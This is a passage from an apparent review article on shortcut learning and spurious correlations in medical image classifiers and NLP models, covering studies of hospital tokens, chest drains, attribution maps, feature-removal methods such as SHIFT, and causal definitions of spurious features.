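Hospital A supplied 97% of the 350 X-rays with pneumonia, and hospital B supplied 60% of the 1,650 without it. If someone draws one X-ray from each group at random, the program ranks them correctly 58% of the time (0.97 × 0.60) and wrongly about 1% of the time. In the other 41% of draws, both X-rays come from the same hospital and their scores tie. Counting each tie as half correct, the AUC is about 0.79. Within either hospital every pair ties, so the AUC is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

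Zech and colleagues ranked their real X-rays only by each hospital system's pneumonia rate and got an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set. The network's 0.931 is a much smaller improvement over that figure than over the 0.5 expected from chance.

A network can only do this if it can tell the hospitals apart. The researchers trained a separate network to identify the hospital system, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH's test X-rays, 99.98% of Mount Sinai's and 95.59% of Indiana's. Heat maps showed that the metal tokens strongly influenced its answers, but removing them would not have hidden the hospital. The researchers divided each X-ray into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 of them were each enough to identify an NIH X-ray with at least 95% certainty. They suggest that differences in how hospitals take, process or compress X-rays leave traces throughout the image.

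This shows that the information is available, but not that a pneumonia detector uses it. To test whether one does, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the share of those cases from each system changed.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC at the training hospitals | AUC at Indiana |
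|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the training hospitals had equal rates of pneumonia, the network did about as well at Indiana as at those hospitals. As the rates moved apart, the networks' scores rose at the training hospitals and fell at Indiana. The rise is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut. The fall is less certain because Indiana had only 39 cases. The networks may also have done worse there because they saw less variety, since nearly all the pneumonia examples in the most uneven sets came from one hospital system.

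The same thing can happen inside one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished inpatient X-rays from emergency department X-rays with no errors on 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1%, against 32.8% of emergency patients). The two departments used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images afterwards.

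Training a model to ignore such a clue can help. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a classifier trained so that its output doesn't depend on whether the X-ray beam passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. This classifier did better at an outside hospital than a standard one.

### COVID-19 detectors built from two collections

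Many early COVID-19 detectors learned from X-rays of infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from another. The disease rate was 100% in one source and 0% in the other, the largest possible difference, so a network could classify every training example correctly just by recognising its source.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such detectors to find out what they had learned. They assembled their first dataset in the usual way, combining 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, gathered from figures in scientific papers and from websites, with the NIH's 112,120 X-rays as negative examples. Their second dataset had 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative X-rays from hospitals in one region of Spain. They expected fewer accidental differences between these two groups, but the positive and negative X-rays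 still came from separate collections and different years.

The detectors had AUCs above 0.99 on new X-rays from the same sources as their training data. When DeGrave and colleagues tested each detector on the other dataset, the AUCs fell to 0.76 and 0.70. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the detectors kept about half of their advantage over guessing in one case and two fifths in the other.

The fall remained even when the researchers counted only the Spanish X-rays on which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The full Spanish set could have been harder to classify because its labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected patient's lungs can look normal, while X-rays chosen for scientific papers probably show clear signs of disease. The fall also occurred with simpler networks.

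A detector trained on patients from one institution gives a rough idea of what to expect without this flaw. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports an AUC of 0.76 for such a detector, and 0.67 on a second set of patients from the same institution. The networks and patients differ too much for an exact comparison, but these scores make 0.99 look suspicious.

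Attribution maps for DeGrave and colleagues' detectors sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the metal tokens, arrows drawn on the published figures, the edges of the picture and the outline of the heart. The researchers then edited some X-rays by hand and reported the results as log odds, which the table converts to probabilities.

| Edit | Predicted probability of COVID-19 before | After |
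|---|---|---|
| Negative X-ray receives the token from a positive one | 0.0001% | 50% |
| Positive X-ray receives the token from a negative one | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| Shoulders in a negative X-ray moved to the top corners | 0.001% | 0.8% |

For each edit, the researchers also moved 1,000 random patches of the same size, and no more than four of them had a larger effect. In the first row, one token changed the detector's output from near certainty to even odds, although the lungs hadn't changed. In the second row, the detector still rated COVID-19 as almost certain despite the wrong token, so it was also relying on other features, which could be signs of disease or further traces of the source.

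To find out what else distinguishes positive X-rays from negative ones, the researchers trained image-generating networks to make each kind look like the other. The networks altered the tokens and the borders, but they also made the lungs cloudier or clearer. Cloudiness is a real sign of the disease, so a detector could have learned it from these data.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their detectors' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. About half of that performance disappeared on outside data, and they argue that some of the rest may come from shortcuts that work in both datasets, such as the patient's position or sex. That is plausible, but they didn't measure how much of the remaining half those shortcuts explain.

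More careful collection seems to help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* compares four collections of COVID-19 X-rays. An image's sharpness and contrast revealed its label in COVIDx, which computer scientists had assembled, but not in the three collections that medical professionals had assembled. Those three could still contain other shortcuts.

### Chest drains and patients already treated

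A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. The drain is easy to see on an X-ray, but the edge of a collapsed lung can be faint.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on the NIH's X-rays. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it had missed had no drain. He then labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set by whether a drain was visible.

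| Pneumothorax cases | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

By his count, 80% of the cases had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflects patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. The network was much worse at finding untreated cases, which can be fatal. It still did far better than guessing on them, so it had also learned something about the disease itself.

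The gap doesn't prove that the network used the drain. Doctors may be more likely to insert drains when the collapse is large, and a large collapse is easier to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides further evidence. Pneumothorax classifiers had performed differently for men and women, and the proportion with drains also differed between the sexes. When the study balanced the data so that drains were equally common in both, it no longer found a significant difference in performance. That is hard to explain if the classifiers ignored the drains.

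### When the correlation is real

The copyright tag told the classifier nothing about horses outside one collection of photographs. The correlations here are mostly facts about medicine. Doctors really do put drains in patients with a collapsed lung. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from inpatients too ill to go to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's patients were outpatients, so a large difference in pneumonia is believable. (Part of it comes from labelling, because Zech and colleagues counted a Mount Sinai X-ray as positive if the radiologist only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.)

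Using such facts can improve predictions as long as the detector is used where it was trained. If ward patients have more pneumonia, a detector that recognises the ward's scanner will be right more often. But the doctor already knows which ward the patient is in and whether there is a tube in the patient's chest. The doctor needs information about the lungs, and a detector can score well while providing little of it.

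Testing at another hospital reveals a shortcut based on one hospital's tokens but may not reveal one based on drains, because other hospitals use drains too. Zech and colleagues point out that a detector that relies on common medical practice may work well elsewhere and still be of little use. Their example is an emergency department, where the detector might miss patients with a new pneumothorax because they arrive without a drain.

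### Medical image models since 2025

Newer models learn from X-rays together with radiologists' reports. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, made the most direct test of whether such models still depend on drains. They gave six of them the NIH's test X-rays and compared two groups, one in which every patient with a pneumothorax had a drain and one in which none did. Their measure was

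adjusted score = 1 − log(AUPRC) / log(share of X-rays with the disease)

where AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is high when the X-rays with the disease rank near the top. Guessing gives about 0 and a perfect ranking gives 1, however common the disease is.

Five of the six models scored higher on cases with drains than on cases without, by 0.09 to 0.30. The exception was CXR-CLIP, which had detected pneumothorax no better than chance on another dataset. As with the older network, part of the gap may exist because cases with drains are easier to see.

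Another weakness is that people labelled drains only in the X-rays that showed a pneumothorax, and a program labelled the rest. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) inspected five images and found drains in three that the program had labelled as having none.

Pedersen and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the image-processing part of MedCLIP, one of the six models. Its AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a much smaller gap than the older network's 0.94 and 0.77. But they seem to have divided the X-rays without a pneumothorax by drain as well. In that case, everyone in the first group has a drain, so the drain can't help the classifier tell who has a pneumothorax. The small gap then doesn't show that the classifier doesn't rely on drains.

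A drain can also lead to a false alarm. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) describes a model that writes out its reasoning. The model wrongly reported a pneumothorax and, when asked for its evidence, gave the presence of a chest drain. This is only one case, and the reason a model gives may not be the real cause of its answer.

Recent models still carry information about where an X-ray came from. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026), a simple classifier given models' internal representations of X-rays picked the right institution out of 37 for 46.6% of the X-rays. Always guessing the most common institution would have been right for 20.3%. For the scanner's manufacturer, the figures were 85.7% and 31.9%. As *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) warns, this doesn't show that the models rely on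 that information.

*RoentMod* (2025) comes closer to showing what models rely on, though the clues it tests are other diseases rather than drains or hospitals. The researchers used an image generator to add one disease to X-rays that had shown none, and every model they tested changed its predictions for other diseases. Adding a lung mass raised the predictions of Ark+, the least affected of the large general-purpose models, by 20 to 58 percentiles for all the other findings. Some of this may come from the generator, which could add faint signs of a second disease along with the first. Radiologists judged that the generator had added the requested disease correctly in 89% to 99% of cases. Including the edited X-rays in training removed the effect, according to *RoentMod*.

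## How the failures were found and how far each method can be trusted

Researchers found the failures described in the earlier sections by examining only the data, testing a trained model from the outside, or inspecting its internals.

| Method | A case it exposed | Claim it supports | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting words and answers | "Tennis" is right for 41% of "What sport is" questions | The correlation is in the data | A model may ignore the correlation |
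| Partial-input baseline | The hypothesis alone often predicts "contradiction" | The correlation is in the data | A model with the full input may use the rest of it, and some clues need both parts |
| Balanced pairs | Networks gave one answer to two clip-art scenes with opposite answers | The model fails to use the core feature in those pairs | The two inputs may be unusually hard to tell apart |
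| Shifted test set | Yes/no scores fell below chance on VQA-CP | The model uses the correlation | Other things may differ too, and a method can score well by reversing its answers |
| Attribution map | A copyright tag on horse pictures | Suggests that the model uses the correlation | It can highlight a clue the model doesn't use, or miss one it does use |
| Editing the input | Hospital tokens on X-rays | The model uses the correlation | The edited input may be unlike anything in training |
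| Reading activations | Models said "yes" to covered objects, although their activations showed that the objects were missing | None directly, only that the information is present | The model may not use the information |
| Changing activations | Gender in a classifier of professions | The model uses the correlation | The changed activations may be unlike any that a real input produces |

With most of these methods, someone has to suspect a problem first and think of counting "tennis" or comparing hospitals. A program can search for clues instead, but a large search, like the one for rules in VQA, also finds matches that are due to chance.

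Researchers can also look for spurious correlations by starting from the examples a model gets wrong. Chan, Amini and El-Assady (2023), in *Which Spurious Correlations Impact Reasoning in NLI Models?*, searched SNLI for sentence pairs that a RoBERTa model had trouble learning and that resembled pairs with a different label. They compared each pair with its neighbours to work out what had caused the model's error. In one pair, the premise was that a man wearing only red pants was doing a trick on a ladder, and the hypothesis was that he was wearing a black shirt. The word "only" makes this a contradiction, but the model predicted "neutral". Many neutral hypotheses in SNLI add a detail that the premise doesn't mention, so the model may have learned to treat any added detail as neutral.

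With GPT-3's help, they also wrote a small set of new examples, and a model designed to be more robust got only about 30% of them right. The low score isn't surprising, because their software showed them which examples were hard for a similar model. They were also the only people who used the software, and they didn't measure how common each pattern was.

### Planting shortcuts to test attribution maps

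Attribution maps can reveal a clue that nobody suspected, as happened with the copyright tag. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested the maps' reliability in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting clues in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training pictures of one category.

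To confirm that a model used the planted clue, the researchers added the clue to pictures that the model had placed in other categories. They counted the model as using the clue if more than 85% of these pictures switched to the clue's category. They counted a model as clean if fewer than 10% switched, whichever clue and category they tried.

They then made maps for pictures with the clue and compared each map with an ideal one that highlights only the clue. Their measure of visual similarity is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The table shows the results for the tag with four common ways of making maps.

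| Type of map | Hand X-rays, model uses tag | Hand X-rays, clean model | Dogs, model uses tag | Dogs, clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag whether or not the model used it, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that a model relies on it. For the dogs, the two models' scores differed by at most 0.07, and the gradient map was closer to the ideal for the clean model. When the clue was a blurred background, none of the four methods reliably showed that the model used it.

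A person who doesn't suspect a tag may only look at pictures without one. Adebayo and colleagues therefore also compared the two models' maps for unaltered pictures, and concluded that the maps would not reveal the problem. Their results for the tag are less conclusive, because for three of the four methods the similarity between the maps was only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak by their own rule of thumb. The maps did differ, but a user would need a clean model for comparison and would still have to work out what the difference meant.

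The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned some of them about possible spurious clues. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation shown | Not warned, clean model | Not warned, model uses clue | Warned, clean model | Warned, model uses clue |
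|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

TCAV measures how much a concept chosen by the user, such as stripes, affects the model's output. The only people who clearly rejected the faulty model were those who had been warned and saw TCAV's results. People who hadn't been warned still rated the faulty model one point lower than the clean one if they saw a SmoothGrad map or TCAV's results. But they rated it 3, the middle of the scale, which hardly counts as a rejection.

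The snow behind the wolves and the copyright tag were easier cases, because both were visible in the test pictures and separate from the animal. Even so, the team that found the tag had missed the blue strips beside the aeroplanes. Maps can reveal unsuspected shortcuts, but maps that look normal are poor evidence that a model has no shortcuts.

### A classifier trained to read the maps

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that these similarity measures are hard to interpret. In a toy task, they compared maps of pure noise with the ideal map and got a similarity of 0.965, where a perfect map scores 1. (Adebayo and colleagues found almost no similarity between random images, so the problem may depend on the pictures.)

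Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human inspector with a classifier. For each planted clue, they trained 100 networks that used it and 100 that didn't, all on computer-drawn shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations of 70 networks of each kind, then tested it on explanations of the remaining 60, one network at a time, to see whether it could identify which networks used the clue. Random guessing would be right half the time.

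The classifier was right at least 98.7% of the time for every clue when given attribution maps for pictures of three-dimensional objects. It did almost as well with maps for pictures that didn't contain the clue and belonged to unrelated categories, although the researchers saw nothing in those maps that would help a person. With maps for flat shapes, it was right 72% to 83% of the time.

The maps therefore contain information that people miss. But the classifier learned from 140 networks with known answers, all involving the same planted clue, and someone looking for an unknown shortcut in a single model has no such examples. The two groups of networks also had different training data, so the classifier may have detected other effects of that difference rather than the use of the clue.

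### Removing gender from a classifier of professions

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, looked for the clue inside the network and removed it there. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, to predict people's professions from Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. The training data included only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test data had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

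Single neurons are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore used sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list:

x = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + b + ε(x)

Here x is the list of activations at one point in the model. Each v is a fixed pattern of activations, called a feature, and f, which is zero for most features, is how active that feature is for the current text. b is the same for every text, and ε is the part of x that the autoencoder fails to capture, which accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance. Nobody chooses the features in advance, but people can often recognise what each one responds to.

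The method, called SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Estimate how much the classifier's loss would change if each feature were zero. The researchers approximated this with gradients, because testing every feature separately would take too long. They kept the 67 features with the largest effects.
2. Have a person inspect each feature, by looking at the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more or less likely. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to the profession. Some of these, for example, promoted words associated with women.
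3. Set those 55 features to zero whenever the classifier runs.
4. If necessary, train the altered classifier further on the same biased biographies.

In the table, the gender column shows how often the answer matched the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. A classifier that ignores gender should score about 50% there. The last column shows the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

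| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed by human judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, after further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons altered using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

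Removing the features made the classifier much more accurate, which is strong evidence that it had relied on gender. Choosing the features by human judgement worked at least as well as choosing them using gender labels. Altering neurons was much less effective, even with those labels.

The result also shows that the original classifier had learned something about professions. If it had used only gender, it would have scored 50% on profession and 100% on gender. Removing features doesn't change its weights on the remaining ones, yet its accuracy on profession rose to 88.5% before any further training. So it must already have given useful weights to signs of profession, but gender had outweighed them.

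Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a way to remove a clue without knowing in advance what it is. In this experiment, though, they had built the dataset and knew the clue was gender, which could have helped them judge the features. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a person would do with a clue they didn't suspect.

### Later tests of the method

The biographies were an easy test. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that 10 of the 55 features come from the model's first step, which converts each word or word piece into numbers. Removing only those 10 raised overall accuracy to 85.6% and accuracy for the worst group to 72.3%. Removing only the other 45 gave 84% overall and 58.5% for the worst group.

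A simpler method worked even better, without an autoencoder. It deletes pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the biased biographies and trains a new classifier on the activations of an early layer. The classifier's accuracy was 93.7% overall and 89.2% for the worst group. With the layer that Marks and colleagues used, accuracy was only 86.5%. The post concludes that SHIFT may still be a good method, but that this dataset can't be used to show that, because the gender clues are mostly individual words. A harder test would involve a clue that can't be deleted from the text.

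Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into an automatic test of autoencoders. They measured how much of the lost accuracy it recovered:

score = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy with balanced training − accuracy before)

For the original experiment, this gives (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86. Karvonen and colleagues extended the test to Gemma-2-2B, a larger language model, and to Amazon reviews, where the two labels were the product category and the customer's rating. Removing features improved the biased classifiers for both models. Newer kinds of autoencoder did better than the standard kind, and one autoencoder was often enough, whereas the original experiment used many.

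They also replaced the human judge with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its agreement with human ratings was moderate, at 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It often failed to recognise features related to a concept. They then tried choosing features with a classifier trained to detect the spurious clue. This is faster and doesn't need a judge, but it requires labels for the clue, so it can't find one that nobody suspects.

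*SAEBench* (2025) made this a standard benchmark, and *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) still uses a version of the score. But a good score doesn't show that autoencoders are better than simpler tools. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that autoencoders looked promising for identifying spurious correlations, but that simple methods without them achieved similar results.

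*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports a newer way to choose which features to remove, which matched or slightly beat SHIFT with three language models. That comparison used the same kind of biographies, so the objection that they are too easy still applies.

### Probes that look for unused images

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. *Mirage Probes*, from June 2026, uses probes to look for answers that a vision-language model gave without relying on the image.

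To find examples of such answers, the researchers first compared each model's responses with and without the image. They counted a response as a mirage if both versions gave the same answer in similar words, and as normal if the response without the image was that the model couldn't answer or was unsure. They left out cases that fitted neither description.

A probe could learn to recognise the topic or wording of a question instead. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times and looked for questions where some wordings led to a mirage and others to a normal response, which gave them pairs with the same image and nearly the same question. For comparison, they also trained a classifier on the words of the responses alone. These are the combined results for three benchmarks, where guessing would give 50%.

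| Model | Linear probe on activations | Classifier on the response's words |
|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B | 72.2% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 61.2% | 52.2% |

The probes did better by 7 and 9 percentage points, so the activations seem to contain information that the words alone don't. The advantage may be slightly inflated, because the researchers reported the best of three ways of averaging the activations. Matching the questions was important because, on a larger set without matched pairs, the words predicted the label better than a linear probe did. A probe trained on such data could easily be using a shortcut.

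Another probe used the difference between the activations with and without the image, and reached 91.8% accuracy for Ovis and 77.4% for Qwen. But the researchers based the labels partly on the response without the image. Activations from that condition are therefore much more closely related to the labels, which makes the probe's higher accuracy less impressive than it looks.

The labels are also only a rough guide to whether the model used the image, because a model that can infer an answer from the text may still read it from the image. The probes may therefore detect questions that are easy to answer from the text rather than answers that ignored the image. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. They hypothesize that some mirages come from the wording and others from a false image that the model constructs internally. Testing this would require changing the activations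 and seeing how the answers change.

### Why changing a feature is stronger evidence

Suppose a feature inside a network is active whenever a picture contains water, and the network usually answers "boat" when that feature is active. This would happen even if the network recognised boats only by their hulls, because boats are usually on water. A probe would find the feature whether or not the network used it to recognise boats. But if an experimenter turns off only that feature and the answer changes, the hull can't explain the change. SHIFT has this advantage over probing, as do the experiments that moved vision-language models' attention from one part of the input to another.

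The change itself can still create a false effect. In an invented network, two internal units, w₁ and w₂, both detect water and have the same value for every real picture. A third value, h, measures how much the object looks like a boat. The network's score for "boat" is

score = h − 5 × |w₁ − w₂|

For any real picture, the last part is zero, so water doesn't affect the score. If h is 3 and both water units are 1, the score is 3. An experimenter who sets only w₁ to zero gets a score of −2 and may conclude that the network relies on water. But removing the water from the picture would set both units to zero and leave the score at 3.

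*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common methods of changing activations often produce values outside the network's normal range. Some of these changes are harmless because the rest of the network doesn't respond to them. Others activate parts of the network that are normally inactive, as in the invented example. Grant and colleagues modified an existing training method to keep the changed activations closer to normal, which reduces the risk of such false effects.

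Tests on edited pictures have a similar problem, because a network may respond to the unnatural edit rather than to the clue. DeGrave and colleagues checked for this in their X-ray experiment by also moving random patches of the same size, which rarely had as large an effect as moving the hospital token. In the experiment with professions, the best safeguard was the test on real biographies. Setting 55 features to zero raised the classifier's accuracy by more than 26 points, and accuracy would probably have fallen if the change had only disrupted the classifier.

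A change can also have too little effect when several features carry the same clue. Removing one may leave the answer almost unchanged because the network can still use the others. This may be why one COVID-19 detector still rated a positive X-ray as almost certainly positive after it was given the token from a negative one.

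## Whether the cases show that networks ignore causal features

People often cite the "yes", "tennis" and "cat" cases in support of a broad conclusion, that neural networks do not rely on causally meaningful features. Written out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. A model can get much of the score without the core feature, because some other feature of the input correlates with the label.
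2. The correlation is not a coincidence. It comes from the way people made the data, so it recurs in the test set and training rewards its use.
3. The trained network uses the correlated feature.
4. That feature is not causally meaningful, because it plays no part in making the label correct.
5. A network with such a shortcut does not also use the core feature.
6. Therefore the network does not rely on causally meaningful features.

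Counts and partial-input baselines have already established premise 1 for the three cases. The other premises are less secure.

### Ruling out coincidence

Any dataset contains some coincidences. If "cat" had appeared mostly in contradictions by chance, the pattern would mostly disappear in new data, and relying on it would not improve a model's test accuracy.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, give a simple test for this. They start from the position that in a language-understanding task, no single word should give away the label. SNLI has three labels, so apart from chance a word should occur with "contradiction" one third of the time. The test measures how far a word is from that:

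z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀ (1 − p₀) / n )

Here p̂ is the observed share, p₀ is the expected share and n is the number of times the word occurs. The denominator is the standard error, which is the typical size of a chance deviation. For "cat", using the 84% of 49 occurrences that Poliak and colleagues reported,

z = (0.84 − 0.333) / √( 0.333 × 0.667 / 49 ) ≈ 7.5

SNLI contains about 28,000 different words, so testing each one would make some look unusual by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore divided the usual significance level of 0.01 by 28,000, which raises the threshold to about five standard errors. "Cat" is well above that threshold even with 49 occurrences. In the full training set, "a cat" occurs 1,718 times, with 85% of those uses in contradictions, and the deviation is about 45 standard errors.

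The threshold is lower for more common words. A word that occurs 49 times needs a share of about 67% to pass it, while a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only about 36%. The test therefore flags many words that a ranking by pointwise mutual information would miss, including common ones such as "for" and "to" in neutral sentences and "there" and "near" in entailments.

Gardner and colleagues also show how a human habit could produce such deviations. In their model, a person draws examples from an unbiased source but throws some away. If there are two labels, and the person rejects a fraction r of the examples in which a word appears with the "wrong" label, then 1 / (2 − r) of the remaining examples with that word have the other label. With three labels, the share is 1 / (3 − 2r), so a share of 84% corresponds to an r of about 0.9, as if the workers had discarded nine out of ten sentences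 about cats that weren't contradictions. Workers don't actually do this, and Gardner and colleagues don't claim that they do. But the share in the model doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, so collecting more sentences in the same way would leave the bias in place and make it more statistically significant.

The test can rule out luck but can't identify the habit. For "cat", the habit is probably writing about a cat when the caption mentions a dog. Premise 2 therefore holds for "cat", which is also why Agrawal and colleagues could call this kind of behaviour in some sense "correct".

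### Giving a trained model one word

Gardner and colleagues tested whether trained models respond to such words by giving an NLI model a single word as the premise with an empty hypothesis, then the reverse, and averaging the two results. For each label, they compared the 50 words most strongly associated with it to the 50 least associated. In a model trained on SNLI, the label's probability was higher for the most strongly associated words by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. In a different model trained on RTE, a dataset about a hundredth the size of SNLI, the difference for entailment was 2.2 points.

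The model had clearly learned the correlations. But its only input was one word and an empty sentence, so the experiment has the same weakness as a partial-input baseline. Gardner and colleagues themselves warn that a model may treat a word differently in context. The edited pictures are better evidence for premise 3, because removing the copyright tag or swapping the hospital's token changed the output while the rest of the picture stayed the same.

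### What "causal" means here

Premise 4 depends on a definition. The usual one comes from intervention: a feature matters causally if changing it, and nothing else, would change the label. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turn this into a requirement on a model. Let Z be something that should not affect the answer, such as the background of a photograph, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been if Z had the value z. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

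f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

A boat detector meets the requirement for backgrounds if it gives the same output for a boat at sea as for the same boat in a car park.

Veitch and colleagues name two ways Z can predict the label without affecting it. One is a common cause. Book buyers may write more cheerful reviews than clothes buyers and also click "helpful" more often, so cheerfulness will predict helpfulness. The other is selection. If a collection includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and horror films get that many only when they are excellent, horror will predict a high rating within the collection.

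The formula doesn't determine what belongs in Z, so someone has to decide. Veitch and colleagues say the decision depends on the application. It is easy for the boats but not for "cat", as these examples show. The examples follow SNLI's convention that a caption mentions everything important.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| A dog is asleep on the sofa. | A cat is asleep on the sofa. | Contradiction |
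| A dog is asleep on the sofa. | A dog is asleep on the sofa. | Entailment |
| A dog is asleep on the sofa. | A horse is asleep on the sofa. | Contradiction |
| A cat is asleep on the sofa. | A cat is asleep on the sofa. | Entailment |

When the premise is about a dog, changing "cat" to "dog" in the hypothesis changes the correct label, so a model whose answer didn't depend on that word would get one of the two versions wrong. But the word alone doesn't determine the label, and "horse" would also make the sentence in the third row false. That sentence is false because "cat" doesn't match the animal in the premise.

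Even the direction of causation is debatable. SNLI workers were given a label and chose words to fit it, so the label helped cause the choice of words. Someone judging the finished pair decides the label from the words.

### Predicting a label and affecting it

Gardner and colleagues call every correlation between a single word and a label spurious, because meaning comes from combinations of words. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that this confuses predicting the label with affecting it. His examples are short restaurant reviews such as "The pizza was not too greasy".

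Suppose reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, so that 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive. Then "pizza" predicts a positive review, although replacing it with "sushi" in any sentence would not change the sentiment. The correlation would disappear or reverse among reviewers with other tastes.

A word can also affect the label without predicting it on its own. Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of "was delicious", "was not delicious", "was disappointing" and "was not disappointing". Half the sentences with "delicious" are positive, as are half of those with "not", so neither word alone predicts the label. But changing "delicious" to "disappointing", or deleting "not", always reverses the sentiment.

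This balance is very fragile. If negation is even slightly more common in negative reviews, some word becomes informative about the label, even if the reviewers weren't careless. Eisenstein concludes that nearly every word in a realistic dataset will correlate with the label, and that we can only identify the problematic correlations by knowing the task. He recommends concentrating on words like "pizza", which predict the label but don't affect it.

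"Cat" in SNLI both predicts the label and affects it. It would count as an artifact under Gardner's test but isn't one of Eisenstein's priorities. The copyright tag on the horse pictures is a clear case of the "pizza" kind.

### Necessary but not sufficient

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, describe the difference with two probabilities:

- The probability of necessity applies to examples that have both the word and the label. It is the chance that the label would change if another word that fits replaced this one.
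- The probability of sufficiency applies to examples that have neither. It is the chance that putting the word in would produce the label.

A director's name in a film review has a low probability of necessity and a low probability of sufficiency. "Not" in an NLI hypothesis often has a high probability of necessity, since removing it usually changes the label, but a low probability of sufficiency, since adding it doesn't reliably produce a contradiction. Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a feature as one minus its probability of sufficiency. They admit that by this standard almost every feature of language is spurious to some degree.

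They did not estimate either probability for "cat", which behaves a little differently from "not". If the premise is about a dog, replacing "cat" with "dog" changes the label but replacing it with "horse" does not, so the probability of necessity for "cat" depends on which replacements count. Its probability of sufficiency is high after that premise and low after one about a cat. As with "not", though, even a perfect reader has to take "cat" into account.

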